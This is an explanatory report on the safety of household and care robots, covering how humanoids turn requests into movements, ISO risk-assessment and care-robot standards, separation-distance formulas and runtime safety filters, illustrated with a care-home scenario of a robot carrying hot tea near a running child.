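# Audit Trails, Continuous Risk Assessment and Human Oversight for Household and Care Robots

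## What household and care robots are and how they decide

A household robot does physical work in a private home, such as fetching things, tidying or folding laundry. A care robot assists, monitors or provides company for a person who needs support, at home or in a care facility. One machine may do both jobs. Robot vacuum cleaners, which do a single task, have worked in homes for years. Newer robots have arms, cameras and control software that learned from data how to move the robot. Many are humanoids, which have a roughly human form, usually with a head, two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) use that term for AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world. They concede that the label is partly marketing to set recent work apart from older robotics.

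A robot arm that can carry a kettle can also scald someone, and in a home there is usually no trained person watching. Families, care homes and regulators therefore need to know how dangerous a robot is in the rooms where it works. They also need a way to step in and, after an accident, records of what happened. How well each of these safeguards can work depends on how the robot turns a request into a movement.

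### What is on sale and on trial

Humanoid robots are still rare, but market researchers disagree about how many are shipped. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, which looks like the top of the range. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* reports just over 22,000 shipments from January to June, so makers would have to ship nearly three times as many in the second half to reach 82,000. Smart Analytics Global estimated 19,100 for the same six months and expects close to 60,000 for the year, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Berg Insight's forecast for the whole of 2026, which I-Connect007 published, was only 16,000, fewer than either of the other firms counted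 by midyear. Presumably the firms do not all count the same machines.

Few humanoid robots go into homes. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026), from the research firm Interact Analysis, reports that makers built more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but only about 10% went into real-world use. The rest served research, data collection and entertainment. According to Counterpoint Research, such uses still took over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%. That leaves at most about a fifth for all other uses, including homes and care.

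NEO is a home humanoid from the Californian company 1X. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month. It weighs 30 kilograms, can carry 25, and has a soft polymer body under a knitted suit. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, notes that it stands five feet six inches tall, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge. Buyers reserved 10,000 in five days, but 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) explains that the early units were going first to the company's staff for testing in homes. As of May 2026, the company planned to reach its first private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

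Competing home robots are further from delivery. A New York startup, Tuesday Labs, is taking $200 deposits on a two-legged home robot named Voxel, with a projected price of $20,000 and US deliveries in 2028 or later. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an industry newsletter, adds that the hardware still needs a major redesign. Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026) reports that Tesla has started producing its Optimus humanoid and that Elon Musk has told investors customer shipments could be ready in 2027. Households may also be able to hire a humanoid cleaner instead of buying one. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) covers a company that charges €26 an hour for this service and has a waiting list.

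Care homes already have more modest robots. Navel, a social robot from a Munich startup, tells jokes, recites poems and runs quizzes for residents. The maker was due to deliver its hundredth unit in March 2026, according to heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*. Pilot projects suggest that Navel can lift the mood in a facility, but it has not yet saved staff any work because it usually needs supervision. In 2024, Evangelische Heimstiftung, a care provider that tested it, named slow responses, speech processing and the lack of independent movement as the main limits. Updates since then have added face recognition, and the maker intends Navel to fetch residents for lunch one day.

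### From a spoken request to a moving arm

When someone says "Bring me my tea" to a humanoid robot, the request passes through roughly the same stages in most makers' designs.

A robot's decisions start with input from its microphones and cameras. 1X's NEO has two wide-angle cameras that take 90 images a second, microphones that detect the direction of a voice, and sensors for tilt and acceleration. Engineers write the code that reads and time-stamps these signals. To turn sound into words, or patches of colour into labels such as "mug" and "person", they train a neural network on many examples until its answers are mostly right. A mumbled word or glare on the floor can cause recognition errors that affect the robot's later decisions.

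Next, a language model or planner breaks the request into steps, such as walking to the kitchen, finding the mug, picking it up and carrying it to the armchair. NEO's built-in language model also draws on earlier conversations, and the robot has a function for recognising when someone is speaking to it. The planner is learned too, although engineers often restrict it to a written list of permitted skills. The planner typically fails by producing a plan that sounds sensible but is unsafe. Perlo and colleagues describe a model that misidentifies an object and then builds a plausible plan around the mistake. They also imagine a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

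The steps then go to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. It treats movement much as a chatbot treats text, by predicting the next token, where a token is one unit from a fixed vocabulary. In a simple version, engineers divide the range of each hand or joint movement into a few hundred small steps and give every step its own token. Other versions produce a short, smooth trajectory instead. Either way, the model amounts to a function

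π_θ(a | o, ℓ),

the probability of each possible action *a*, given the current images *o* and the instruction ℓ. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, often billions of numbers, which training has adjusted. Roboticists call such a function a policy. This stage is learned from end to end. 1X's version is Redwood AI, which 1X's *NEO* order page presents as the model for learning and repeating tasks.

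A motion controller converts the chosen movement into commands for the motors, typically hundreds of times a second, and keeps the robot balanced while it walks. Engineers traditionally wrote controllers from equations describing the robot's masses and joints. Many newer walking controllers are neural networks trained in simulation, and a controller can also combine the two approaches. Behaviour that works in simulation may fail on a real carpet, a problem known as the "reality gap".

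Alongside this chain, the robot has safety functions, which are parts of the control system meant to prevent harm, such as a speed limit or a protective stop. Engineers write them as fixed rules based on a few simple measurements (speed, force, distance, tilt). Good practice is to keep these rules separate from the learned model so that a strange output from it cannot override them. The separation is not always complete, because a rule that slows the arm near people depends on a detector that may itself be learned. 1X says that NEO's on-board AI computer handles "safety-critical functions" as well as perception and reasoning. Owners can also add rules, such as the "no go" zones that The Robot Report says NEO will not enter.

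Finally, some control may come from outside the building. NEO does most of its computing on board but has Wi-Fi and 5G, and its abilities change with software updates. Navel supplements its on-board processing with European servers. For chores that NEO has not learned, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely, so the employee is another possible cause of the robot's actions.

### Why nobody can check a learned policy line by line

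A written rule might limit a robot's hand to 25 centimetres a second when a person is within one metre. An inspector can read the rule, ask whether the numbers are right, and test it at 99 and 101 centimetres. A learned policy has no such rule to read. Its code is short and specifies only how to multiply and add the weights. The weights determine the behaviour, but no single weight stands for "child" or "hot". An engineer who finds a bad movement has no faulty line to correct, and retraining to fix that movement may alter others.

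Perlo and colleagues point to established tools with mathematical guarantees, such as control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a region that engineers have defined as safe. Engineers can use such a tool to constrain a learned policy. But the guarantee holds only if the robot perceives the room correctly, so it may not protect a child the cameras missed.

The remaining option is testing, which covers only a sample of the situations the robot might meet. If a robot completes *n* test movements without a failure, and the tests are independent and resemble real use, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million movements without a failure, or 300 days of testing at 10,000 movements a day, for one version of the software. Systems that keep learning after the test are even harder to test,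 and Perlo and colleagues argue that existing safety testing methods do not suit them.

Even a highly reliable robot can make many errors. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 errors a day. At 99.99% reliability, it still makes one. If fetching tea takes fifty movements, each 99% reliable and independent of the others, the chance of doing it without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Most errors are harmless, such as fumbling a spoon or needing a second try at a door handle, and the robot can often correct them with its next movement. However, errors are not really independent. They tend to cluster in situations that were rare in the training data, which probably include a child running at the robot.

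### How a home differs from a factory

Most working robots are still industrial machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars. The people around them are trained, fences or floor markings keep others out, and a supervisor can stop the line. Jang and colleagues call the home "the world's most diverse environment", a promotional phrase that nonetheless seems right. Furniture gets moved, and there are toys and perhaps a cat on the floor. Some guests have never met a robot, and a toddler may try to hold its hand. The owner has probably not read the manual. Care homes have staff, but Navel's record shows that a robot that needs a care worker beside it takes up the time it was meant to free. Research covers these settings only partly. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, fewer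 with cybersecurity or social questions, and that safety standards lag behind the technology.

Responsibility is also spread over more people than in a factory. The resident lives with the robot and gives it many of its instructions, but may be frail or confused. Family members often choose the robot, pay for it and set it up, then go home. A care worker is nearby for part of the day, usually with other residents to look after. Visitors have not agreed to anything and may not know that the robot has cameras. The maker, which EU law calls the "manufacturer" or "provider", designs the robot, puts it on the market and often keeps changing its software. The deployer is the organisation that uses the robot in its work, such as a care home or a cleaning firm that sends a robot to homes by the hour. A private household is usually not a deployer in law, so when a family buys its own robot, there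 may be no organisation on site with a duty to watch it.

### Tea in the lounge

Suppose a resident with dementia has asked for tea in the lounge of a care home. A two-legged humanoid robot is carrying a full mug towards her armchair when her four-year-old grandson, who is visiting with his mother, runs out from behind a sofa and across the robot's path. The only care worker on duty is in another room. If the boy is two metres away and running at two metres a second, the robot has about one second to act.

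The robot in this scene is somewhat more advanced than those now on sale. Rachman and colleagues describe a similar scene set in 2036, with humanoids handing coffee to residents, and quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Engineers are already familiar with the difficulty, though. An abrupt stop may throw the tea forward over the boy, and a swerve may take it towards the resident. Cutting the power is worse, because the robot is dynamically stable, meaning it needs power and active control to stay upright and may fall if someone switches it off.

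A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Here the hazards are the hot tea, the moving arm and the weight of a robot that might topple. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The same mug of tea is a small risk in an empty kitchen and a much larger one in the lounge with a child nearby. Risk assessment means identifying the hazards, estimating the risk they pose and judging whether it is acceptable. It becomes continuous when it goes on after the robot is sold, both moment by moment inside the robot and over months across all robots of the same model.

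Human oversight is people's ability to follow what the robot is doing and to correct or stop it. In the lounge, the care worker cannot act within a second, so useful oversight would have to come earlier, for instance as a decision that the robot carries no hot drinks during visiting hours. An audit trail is the full set of records from which an authorised person can reconstruct what the robot did, which software it was running and who instructed it. If the boy were burned, his mother would want an audit trail, since the resident may not remember what she asked for. The trail also matters if he gets past and the tea stays in the mug, because nobody in the room is likely to report a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

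## Assessing risk before a robot is sold

Manufacturers can foresee much of what could go wrong in the lounge long before the robot arrives, because they know that hot tea scalds, children run, and two-legged machines fall over. The usual method for assessing these risks comes from ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its standards are voluntary, although a law can give them weight, as the EU's Machinery Regulation does. ISO 12100 sets out principles for all machinery. Other standards cover one aspect of machinery, such as ISO 13849 on control systems, or one kind of machine, such as ISO 13482 on care robots. Where a standard for one kind of machine differs from the general ones, it takes precedence.

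### The procedure of ISO 12100

An assessment begins by setting the robot's limits, which cover what it is for, where it will work, who will be near it and how people might foreseeably misuse it. ISO (2019) published guidelines on applying the procedure to care robots, and one of the worked examples, a robot that fetches and carries for elderly people in private homes, is close to the tea scenario. The robot is 1.5 metres tall, weighs 150 kilograms and has four wheels, one arm and a folding tray. It travels at up to one metre a second, and its tasks include pouring and serving drinks. During the assessment, the designers narrow its limits to flat floors without steps and to non-hazardous objects, which seems to exclude knives and very hot things, including hot tea.

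Makers may do this, and it is often sensible. But this robot also starts a task when someone places an object on its tray, and a resident with dementia can put a mug of hot tea there. Such misuse is foreseeable, so the maker has to make it less likely or allow for it. Suppose the maker of the humanoid in the lounge sees hot drinks as a selling point and keeps them within the limits, along with confused residents and visiting children.

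The assessor next lists the hazards, with the event that could trigger each one and the harm that could follow. Besides the hot tea, the moving arm and the toppling robot, a careful assessor would note that the resident may grab the mug before the robot has stopped.

The assessor then estimates each risk. The graph in ISO's guidelines uses four factors: how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could notice and get out of the way. The result is an index from 1 to 6, with 5 and 6 counting as high. The maker decides which index is still acceptable and normally has to justify the choice. ISO defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", which are hard for an engineering department to know.

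If a risk is too high, the maker reduces it in a fixed order:

1. **Safe design** removes the hazard or shrinks it. The robot could serve tea at drinking temperature, in a half-full cup with a lid, or have wheels instead of legs.
2. **Protective measures** guard against whatever hazard remains. The robot could slow down near people, or refuse to lift a mug that a heat sensor finds too hot.
3. **Instructions** warn people about what is left. The manual could advise against hot drinks while children are visiting.

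A maker may move down the list only when the step above is impossible or insufficient. Instructions come last because they work only if someone reads and follows them, and the boy's mother has never seen the manual. A ban on hot drinks during visiting hours would be much more effective if the maker built it into the robot's software.

Finally, the assessor estimates the risks again and checks whether the measures have created new ones. For example, the resident may find a lid hard to drink through, so staff may take it off. The assessor repeats the cycle until every remaining risk is acceptable.

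### How reliable the protection has to be

The maker might rely on a safety function that slows the robot gently and keeps the mug level whenever someone comes near, but that function can fail. Under ISO 13849, designers therefore judge severity, exposure and avoidability to work out the function's required performance level, from *a* (the least demanding) to *e* (the most demanding).

Fresh tea can scar a four-year-old for life, so the injury counts as serious. Exposure counts as "seldom" if it happens no more than once every fifteen minutes and takes up no more than 5% of the operating time. A robot that works ten hours a day and makes twelve two-minute trips with hot drinks, at least fifteen minutes apart, exposes people for 24 minutes, or 4% of the time, so its exposure is "seldom". The boy is already running and has about one second, so he has almost no chance of getting out of the way.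 Serious injury, "seldom" exposure and little chance of avoidance lead to level *d*.

| Required level | Judgements that lead to it | Dangerous failures permitted per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| a | Slight injury, seldom exposed, avoidable | 10 to 100 |
| b | Slight injury, and either frequent exposure or little chance of avoidance | 3 to 10 |
| c | Slight injury with both of these, or serious injury with neither | 1 to 3 |
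| d | Serious injury, and either frequent exposure or little chance of avoidance | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | Serious injury with both | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Level *d* permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, on average. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone, but it causes an injury only if somebody needs protection before the fault is found. One robot working ten hours a day would average less than one such failure in about 270 years, though a fleet of 10,000 could still have up to 36 a year.

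The required level is sensitive to the assumptions. If the robot does the whole tea round, with a trip every five minutes, exposure becomes frequent and the required level rises to *e*, which is ten times stricter. If a good lid lets out only a trickle, the injury becomes slight and the level for the original twelve trips falls to *b*. A cheap plastic lid can therefore lower the level required of the electronics by two grades, which is a good reason to put safe design first.

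A failure rate also leaves out some dangerous errors. Engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of parts such as sensors and relays, and for software ISO 13849 prescribes a careful development process instead of a number. The rate therefore does not count a neural network overlooking a child on the floor. If the safety function depends on such a network, the maker could try to prove its reliability by testing. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating level *d* would take about three million hours without a miss, or more than 340 years for a single robot running day and night. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each running ten hours a day, could collect those hours in a month, but only after customers had bought the robots.

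### ISO 13482, the standard for care robots

ISO 13482:2014, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, was the first safety standard for robots that serve people outside industry. It allows robots to touch people and to work among them without fences. It concentrates on three types. Mobile servant robots fetch things or give information. Physical assistant robots, such as exoskeletons, support a person's movements. Person carrier robots transport people. The tea-carrying humanoid would be a mobile servant robot, and it would belong to the higher-risk group within that type unless it is small and light.

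The standard excludes medical devices, toys, industrial and military robots, robots that fly or travel on water, and any robot faster than 20 kilometres an hour. The medical exclusion depends on the robot's purpose. An exoskeleton is a medical device when it compensates for a patient's disability, but not when it helps a nurse lift that patient. A robot that serves drinks and also dispenses medication falls into both categories, and under ISO's guidelines its maker should consider both sets of standards. If a care home uses a drinks robot to deliver medication, that use may therefore fall outside the original assessment.

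An annex lists significant hazards, and designers can use it as a checklist alongside the longer list in ISO 12100. The main text then gives possible safe designs, protective measures and instructions for each kind of hazard. These include hazards common to other machines, such as batteries, noise and sharp edges, and hazards more particular to robots, such as navigation errors, people's failure to notice the robot, and "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". ISO's guidelines make the maker fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions, and a user who follows the intended use bears no responsibility for them. The guidelines justify this partly by the low autonomy of robots at the time, "often limited to simple autonomous decisions", which does not describe a humanoid with a vision-language-action model.

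The standard is weakest on numerical limits. ISO acknowledged in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on how hard a robot can hit someone before causing pain or injury. It left fuller data on children, elderly people and pregnant women to future editions. Two years later, a technical specification on collaborative robots set limits on force, pressure and speed for factories (*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). But those limits are for adult workers, and a frail resident may break a bone in a collision that would only bruise a factory worker.

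### The unfinished revision

ISO has been revising the standard for several years. According to *Robotics*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, the 2014 committee had little real-world experience to draw on and paid too little attention to the differences between robot types. Some requirements also did not match the parts that makers could buy. ISO therefore aimed to make the new edition more specific and realistic.

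ISO's 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and professional service robots, so it would apply to a cleaning company's humanoid as well as a family's. The committee dropped the clauses on carrying people, expanded those on wearable robots, and added cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. Several of its headings are relevant to the tea example, including extreme temperatures, instability while carrying loads and instability after a collision. Most hazards now have a section on verification and validation, which means checking that a protective measure works.

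The draft also refers makers to ISO 13855, a standard for working out how far from a machine a sensor must detect an approaching person. The basic formula multiplies the person's speed by the machine's response time and adds a margin. The standard assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. If the humanoid takes 0.8 seconds to respond, the distance is 1.28 metres before the margin, ignoring the robot's own movement. The boy runs at two metres a second, so for him the distance rises to 1.6 metres. In a footnote, ISO's committee requires makers who use such figures to consider whether they suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". The warning is sensible, but each maker still has to find better figures.

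Some articles date the update to 2025, probably because the final draft reached ISO's approval stage that July. *Robotics*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft as "ISO/FDIS 13482:2025" (FDIS means "final draft international standard"). In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still showed the draft in the approval phase, with the 2014 edition in force. The testing company Intertek already refers to "the updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard" in publicity for its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The new edition may have been published since, or Intertek may only expect it this year. Until ISO's catalogue confirms publication, the 2014 edition is safer to cite.

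### The gap for robots on legs

The 2014 standard and its draft revision both have a clause on stability control, but neither has a separate clause for robots that walk. The servant robot in ISO's worked example has four wheels, so it stays upright without power, unlike a dynamically stable humanoid.

ISO is preparing a standard for such machines, but only for industry. The draft of ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers both legged and wheeled robots of this kind. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For robots used elsewhere, the draft refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, which has no specific rules for walking. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, published by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work, describes a three-year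 timetable starting in July 2025, so even the industrial standard is unlikely before mid-2028.

The industrial work may not transfer easily to homes. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a safety system that supervises a humanoid from outside, using certified components in a partly enclosed workspace. This external system could be evaluated by established methods, but the robot's own reaction to its commands could only be characterised, not certified. Few homes will have certified sensors around the walls, and under ISO's guidelines a care robot is expected to carry its protective devices with it.

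Other projects fill parts of the gap. ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* includes a final draft on measuring how well legged service robots walk. A maker could use the results as evidence of stability, but they do not show what happens when a child runs into the robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which sets out rules common to industrial and service robots, is at a much earlier stage, as a working draft. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a guide for a French trade magazine reviewed five ISO texts in September 2026 that were meant to govern the safety of humanoid and legged mobile robots, none of which had been published yet.

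An IEEE study group on humanoids also identified balance as a priority. IEEE is an engineering association that writes standards, though this group produced only a plan for future ones. According to The Robot Report, the group of more than 60 people interviewed suppliers and users and called for work on balance, fall behaviour and interaction with people. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, the group's leader, Prather, adds that the main concerns depend on the setting. In a warehouse they are mechanical stability and safe lifting, while in elder care they include physical contact and emotional trust.

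### Household appliances, service robots and ethical hazards

Three other documents take different approaches to home robots. IEC 63682 is a draft from the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's counterpart for electrical equipment. BSI's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is the British version of the draft, dated 23 January 2026. Its title indicates that it covers the safety of robots in homes and similar places. The subtitle, "Particular requirements", is the usual wording for rules that add to a general standard on household appliances. That would put a home humanoid in the same family of standards as washing machines and kettles, which is reasonable for dealing with shocks, fire and hot surfaces.

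UL 3300 is a North American standard for non-industrial robots used for service, communication, information, education and entertainment in homes and businesses. UL Solutions, the testing company associated with the standard, has opened a laboratory in South Korea for such robots, including those for healthcare and personal assistance, according to The Robot Report. A maker selling on both sides of the Atlantic may need to satisfy both UL 3300 and ISO 13482, and passing one does not show that a robot meets the other.

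BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design and use of robots, extends risk assessment to ethical hazards, meaning possible sources of psychological, social or environmental harm. Examples are deception, loss of privacy, overreliance and treating a robot as if it were human. In the lounge, the resident might believe that the humanoid is a nurse, or stop asking staff for company because the robot always answers. An ordinary hazard list could easily leave out both. A test can show that a surface is cool enough to touch, but BS 8611 offers guidance without pass marks, so a maker cannot use it to show that a robot's level of deception is acceptable.

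### What critics say is missing

Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argued that ISO 13482:2014 cannot guarantee people's safety in public places because it has no requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. In their view, it treats households and offices as if they had the same hazards as a street. They singled out crowds, unwritten rules about personal space, and people's misbehaviour towards robots. They proposed amending the standard or writing a new one.

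Their criticism also applies to a care home's lounge, which is formally private but may at times hold a dozen relatives who have never encountered the robot and a few children who may push it to see what happens. The draft revision extends to professional service robots and retains a section on people's awareness of robots. It has no heading for crowds or misbehaviour, although a maker should identify some of these risks when assessing foreseeable misuse.

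Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, makes a more basic objection in a May 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*. Lee argues that safety at home depends on how the person and the robot affect each other. The boy may run closer because the robot has slowed down and looks friendly, and the robot then has to react to a child beside the mug. A test of the robot alone would miss this. Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictability, but objects that they provide no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from the relationship. Lee also asks whose way of walking counts as normal, and notes that older people are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

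The committee does not appear to have answered Lee directly. BSI's notice suggests one defence, that requirements have to be achievable with the parts on the market. Paul Yu, a member of ISO's working group on service robots, shows in Intertek's *How Robotics Safety and Design Shape Human Trust* (2026) that the group's members do think about these situations. Yu mentions children who run suddenly, slow-moving elderly people and "curious hands reaching out", and writes that a robot must stay safe even when someone handles it "incorrectly". However, Yu's article appeared three months before Lee's interview, and it describes a goal but not how to test for it.

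Lee's criticism is too broad in places. Standards bodies have no inspectors, so enforcement is up to legislators, and the 2024 draft does include verification sections for autonomous decisions and for people's awareness of the robot. But Lee is right about the hardest part, which is testing how a person and a robot respond to each other's mistakes. A laboratory can measure a robot's braking distance with a dummy that walks in a straight line, but it is much harder to specify a test in which a person with dementia misunderstands the robot, the robot misreads the response, and each makes the other's next mistake more likely. A useful test would need a varied group of older participants, and someone would have to decide how much risk they should bear.

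### What a one-time assessment takes for granted

To assess a robot's risks before sale, its maker needs to know where it will work. Engineers can visit and measure a factory, but the maker of a home robot has to imagine the surroundings. According to ISO's guidelines, even identical robots pose different risks in different surroundings or with different users. For example, a humanoid in a care home with wide corridors and few visitors poses different risks from the same model in a care home that hosts a weekly playgroup.

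The assessment also depends on a nearly complete list of hazards. Engineers can produce one for a machine that repeats a few movements, because they know those movements in advance. A robot that runs a learned policy can combine objects and actions in ways that nobody listed. For instance, it might warm a resident's blanket on the kettle because it has learned that she likes warm things.

Finally, the maker's assessment relies on the robot staying the same after it is sold. ISO's guidelines call for a new risk assessment by whoever alters the software beyond the specified limits. This works when a company turns a servant robot into a medical one, but less well when a robot adapts to its household. If the humanoid gradually learns to cut behind the sofa because the lounge is empty most mornings, no engineer has altered anything, and the guidelines make nobody responsible for checking that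 route before the boy's next visit.

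## Assessing risk while the robot is working

People who assess a robot before it is sold cannot predict when a boy will come out from behind the sofa, two metres from a full mug of tea. The robot itself has to estimate the risk and act on it before he reaches the mug.

### A cycle that repeats many times a second

While it works, the robot repeats a short cycle. It senses where people and objects are, predicts where they will be over the next second or so, and estimates the risk of its planned movement. Then it allows the movement, slows it, changes it or stops it. In the lounge, the robot might detect a boy two metres away, predict that he will cross its path, and slow down. A tenth of a second later, the boy is 20 centimetres closer, and the robot estimates the risk again. Investigators may want these estimates after an accident, which is a reason to store them.

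The simplest estimates use only distance. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis et al., 2025) calculates a score that is 1 when a person is within the minimum safe distance and 0 when the person is beyond the robot's reach. This makes sense for an arm fixed to a table. A humanoid can hurt someone well beyond its reach by walking into them, toppling onto them or splashing them with hot tea, so its score should fall to zero at a much greater distance.

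The robot can then turn distance into speed. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner watches two zones around an industrial arm. The arm stops when someone enters the inner, protective zone and works at full speed when the outer, warning zone is empty. In between, the controller multiplies full speed by a factor that rises in a straight line:

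s(d) = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

Here *d* is the distance to the nearest person, d₀ is the edge of the protective zone and d₁ is the edge of the warning zone. If the protective zone ends at one metre and the warning zone at three, the robot slows to half speed when a person is two metres away.

### How much distance the robot needs

The size of the protective zone comes from a method called speed and separation monitoring, which engineers developed for industrial robots that work beside people. The method appeared in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. As *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* explains, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, moved the formulas into a normative annex, meaning one that a maker has to follow to comply with the standard. The robot must be able to stop before it reaches the person, so it has to keep at least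 this distance:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

- **v_h** is the person's speed towards the robot.
- **v_r** is the robot's speed towards the person.
- **T_r** is the reaction time, from the person's movement to the start of braking.
- **T_s** is the stopping time, from the start of braking to a standstill.
- **B** is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- **C** is the intrusion distance, a margin for how far someone can reach into the zone before the sensor registers it.
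- **Z** is the uncertainty about where the person and the robot are.

Suppose a child walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot approaches at 0.5 metres a second. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in another 0.5 seconds, travelling 0.125 metres as it brakes. The margins C and Z total 0.20 metres.

S = 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.20 ≈ 1.55 metres

The child's movement makes up almost three quarters of this distance. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 21 centimetres. If the robot waited a second longer for a large AI model to interpret the scene, it would need over two metres more, so this calculation has to run on fast, simple software.

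The boy in the lounge is running at two metres a second, which raises the required distance to about 1.83 metres. The robot first detects him at two metres, so it can barely stop in time, and braking that hard may spill the tea. If a gentle stop takes a full second and 25 centimetres, the required distance is 2.95 metres, and the boy is already too close when the robot detects him. If the robot were moving at 0.2 metres a second, the same gentle braking would need only about 1.5 metres. The robot therefore has to slow down as it nears the sofa, even if it hasn't detected anyone.

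The answer depends heavily on the inputs. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a person moving at 0.8 metres a second and a small arm that reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in 0.15 seconds, which gives roughly 35 centimetres. Such figures need to cover worst cases as well as typical ones. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional safety standards call for validated worst-case computing times and allowance for hardware faults.

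Worst cases are harder to establish for a humanoid than for an industrial arm. An arm's position is typically uncertain by about 0.1 millimetres, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, whereas a walking robot's estimate of its position may be off by centimetres. The walking robot's stopping time also depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore presents its separation distance as a bound based on the slowest measured stop.

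### Why the formula fails in a hallway

In a hallway one metre wide, a robot half a metre wide leaves at most half a metre for anyone to pass. Even as the robot's speed approaches zero, the formula requires 1.6 × 0.2 + 0.20 = 0.52 metres, because the person keeps moving while the robot reacts. Slowing down is therefore not enough, and the robot has to stand still whenever someone passes.

If the robot stops when a person is 1.55 metres away and waits until they are 1.55 metres past it, a resident with a walking frame, moving at 0.4 metres a second, delays it for nearly eight seconds. A resident who pauses to look at the robot delays it for longer. Just before lunch, a robot in a care home corridor might hardly move. It could measure each person's speed instead of assuming 1.6 metres a second, but to keep walking at its normal pace it would still need to be about 70 centimetres from someone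 moving at 0.4 metres a second.

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), engineers recalculated the distance every tenth of a second and surrounded each part of the arm with a virtual sphere that grew as the arm sped up. Production still took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions, even though factories have more room than homes.

The alternative is to allow contact but keep it gentle. Under power and force limiting, which *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) sets out alongside the distance rule, the robot may touch someone if the energy of the impact stays below a threshold. For a simple collision, the highest permitted speed is

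v_max = F_max / √(kμ), with μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

where F_max is the force that the body part can tolerate, *k* its stiffness, and m_r and m_h the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With illustrative values of 140 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre, a 5-kilogram arm and a 40-kilogram chest, the limit is about 0.42 metres a second. If a frail resident can tolerate only half the force, the speed limit halves too.

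A home robot will probably need to keep its distance in open rooms and move gently in doorways. It also has to recognise whether the person it might touch is a care worker, a frail resident or a child.

### Monitors and filters outside the learned model

A runtime monitor is software that checks the robot's state or planned action against limits and can block or change the action. It sits between the learned model and the motors, so it can reject a dangerous movement without an explanation of why the model proposed it. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues for this separation, with a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

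A safety filter is a monitor that changes the proposed movement as little as possible. Many filters use the control barrier functions that Perlo and colleagues recommend. Let *h* be the spare distance, meaning the actual distance to the person minus the required one. The filter permits only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number chosen by the engineers. With γ = 2 per second and half a metre to spare, the spare distance may shrink by up to one metre a second. With ten centimetres to spare, it may shrink by only 0.2 metres a second, and with nothing to spare it may not shrink at all. In each cycle the filter looks for the permitted movement closest to the one the model proposed. In an empty room it changes nothing.

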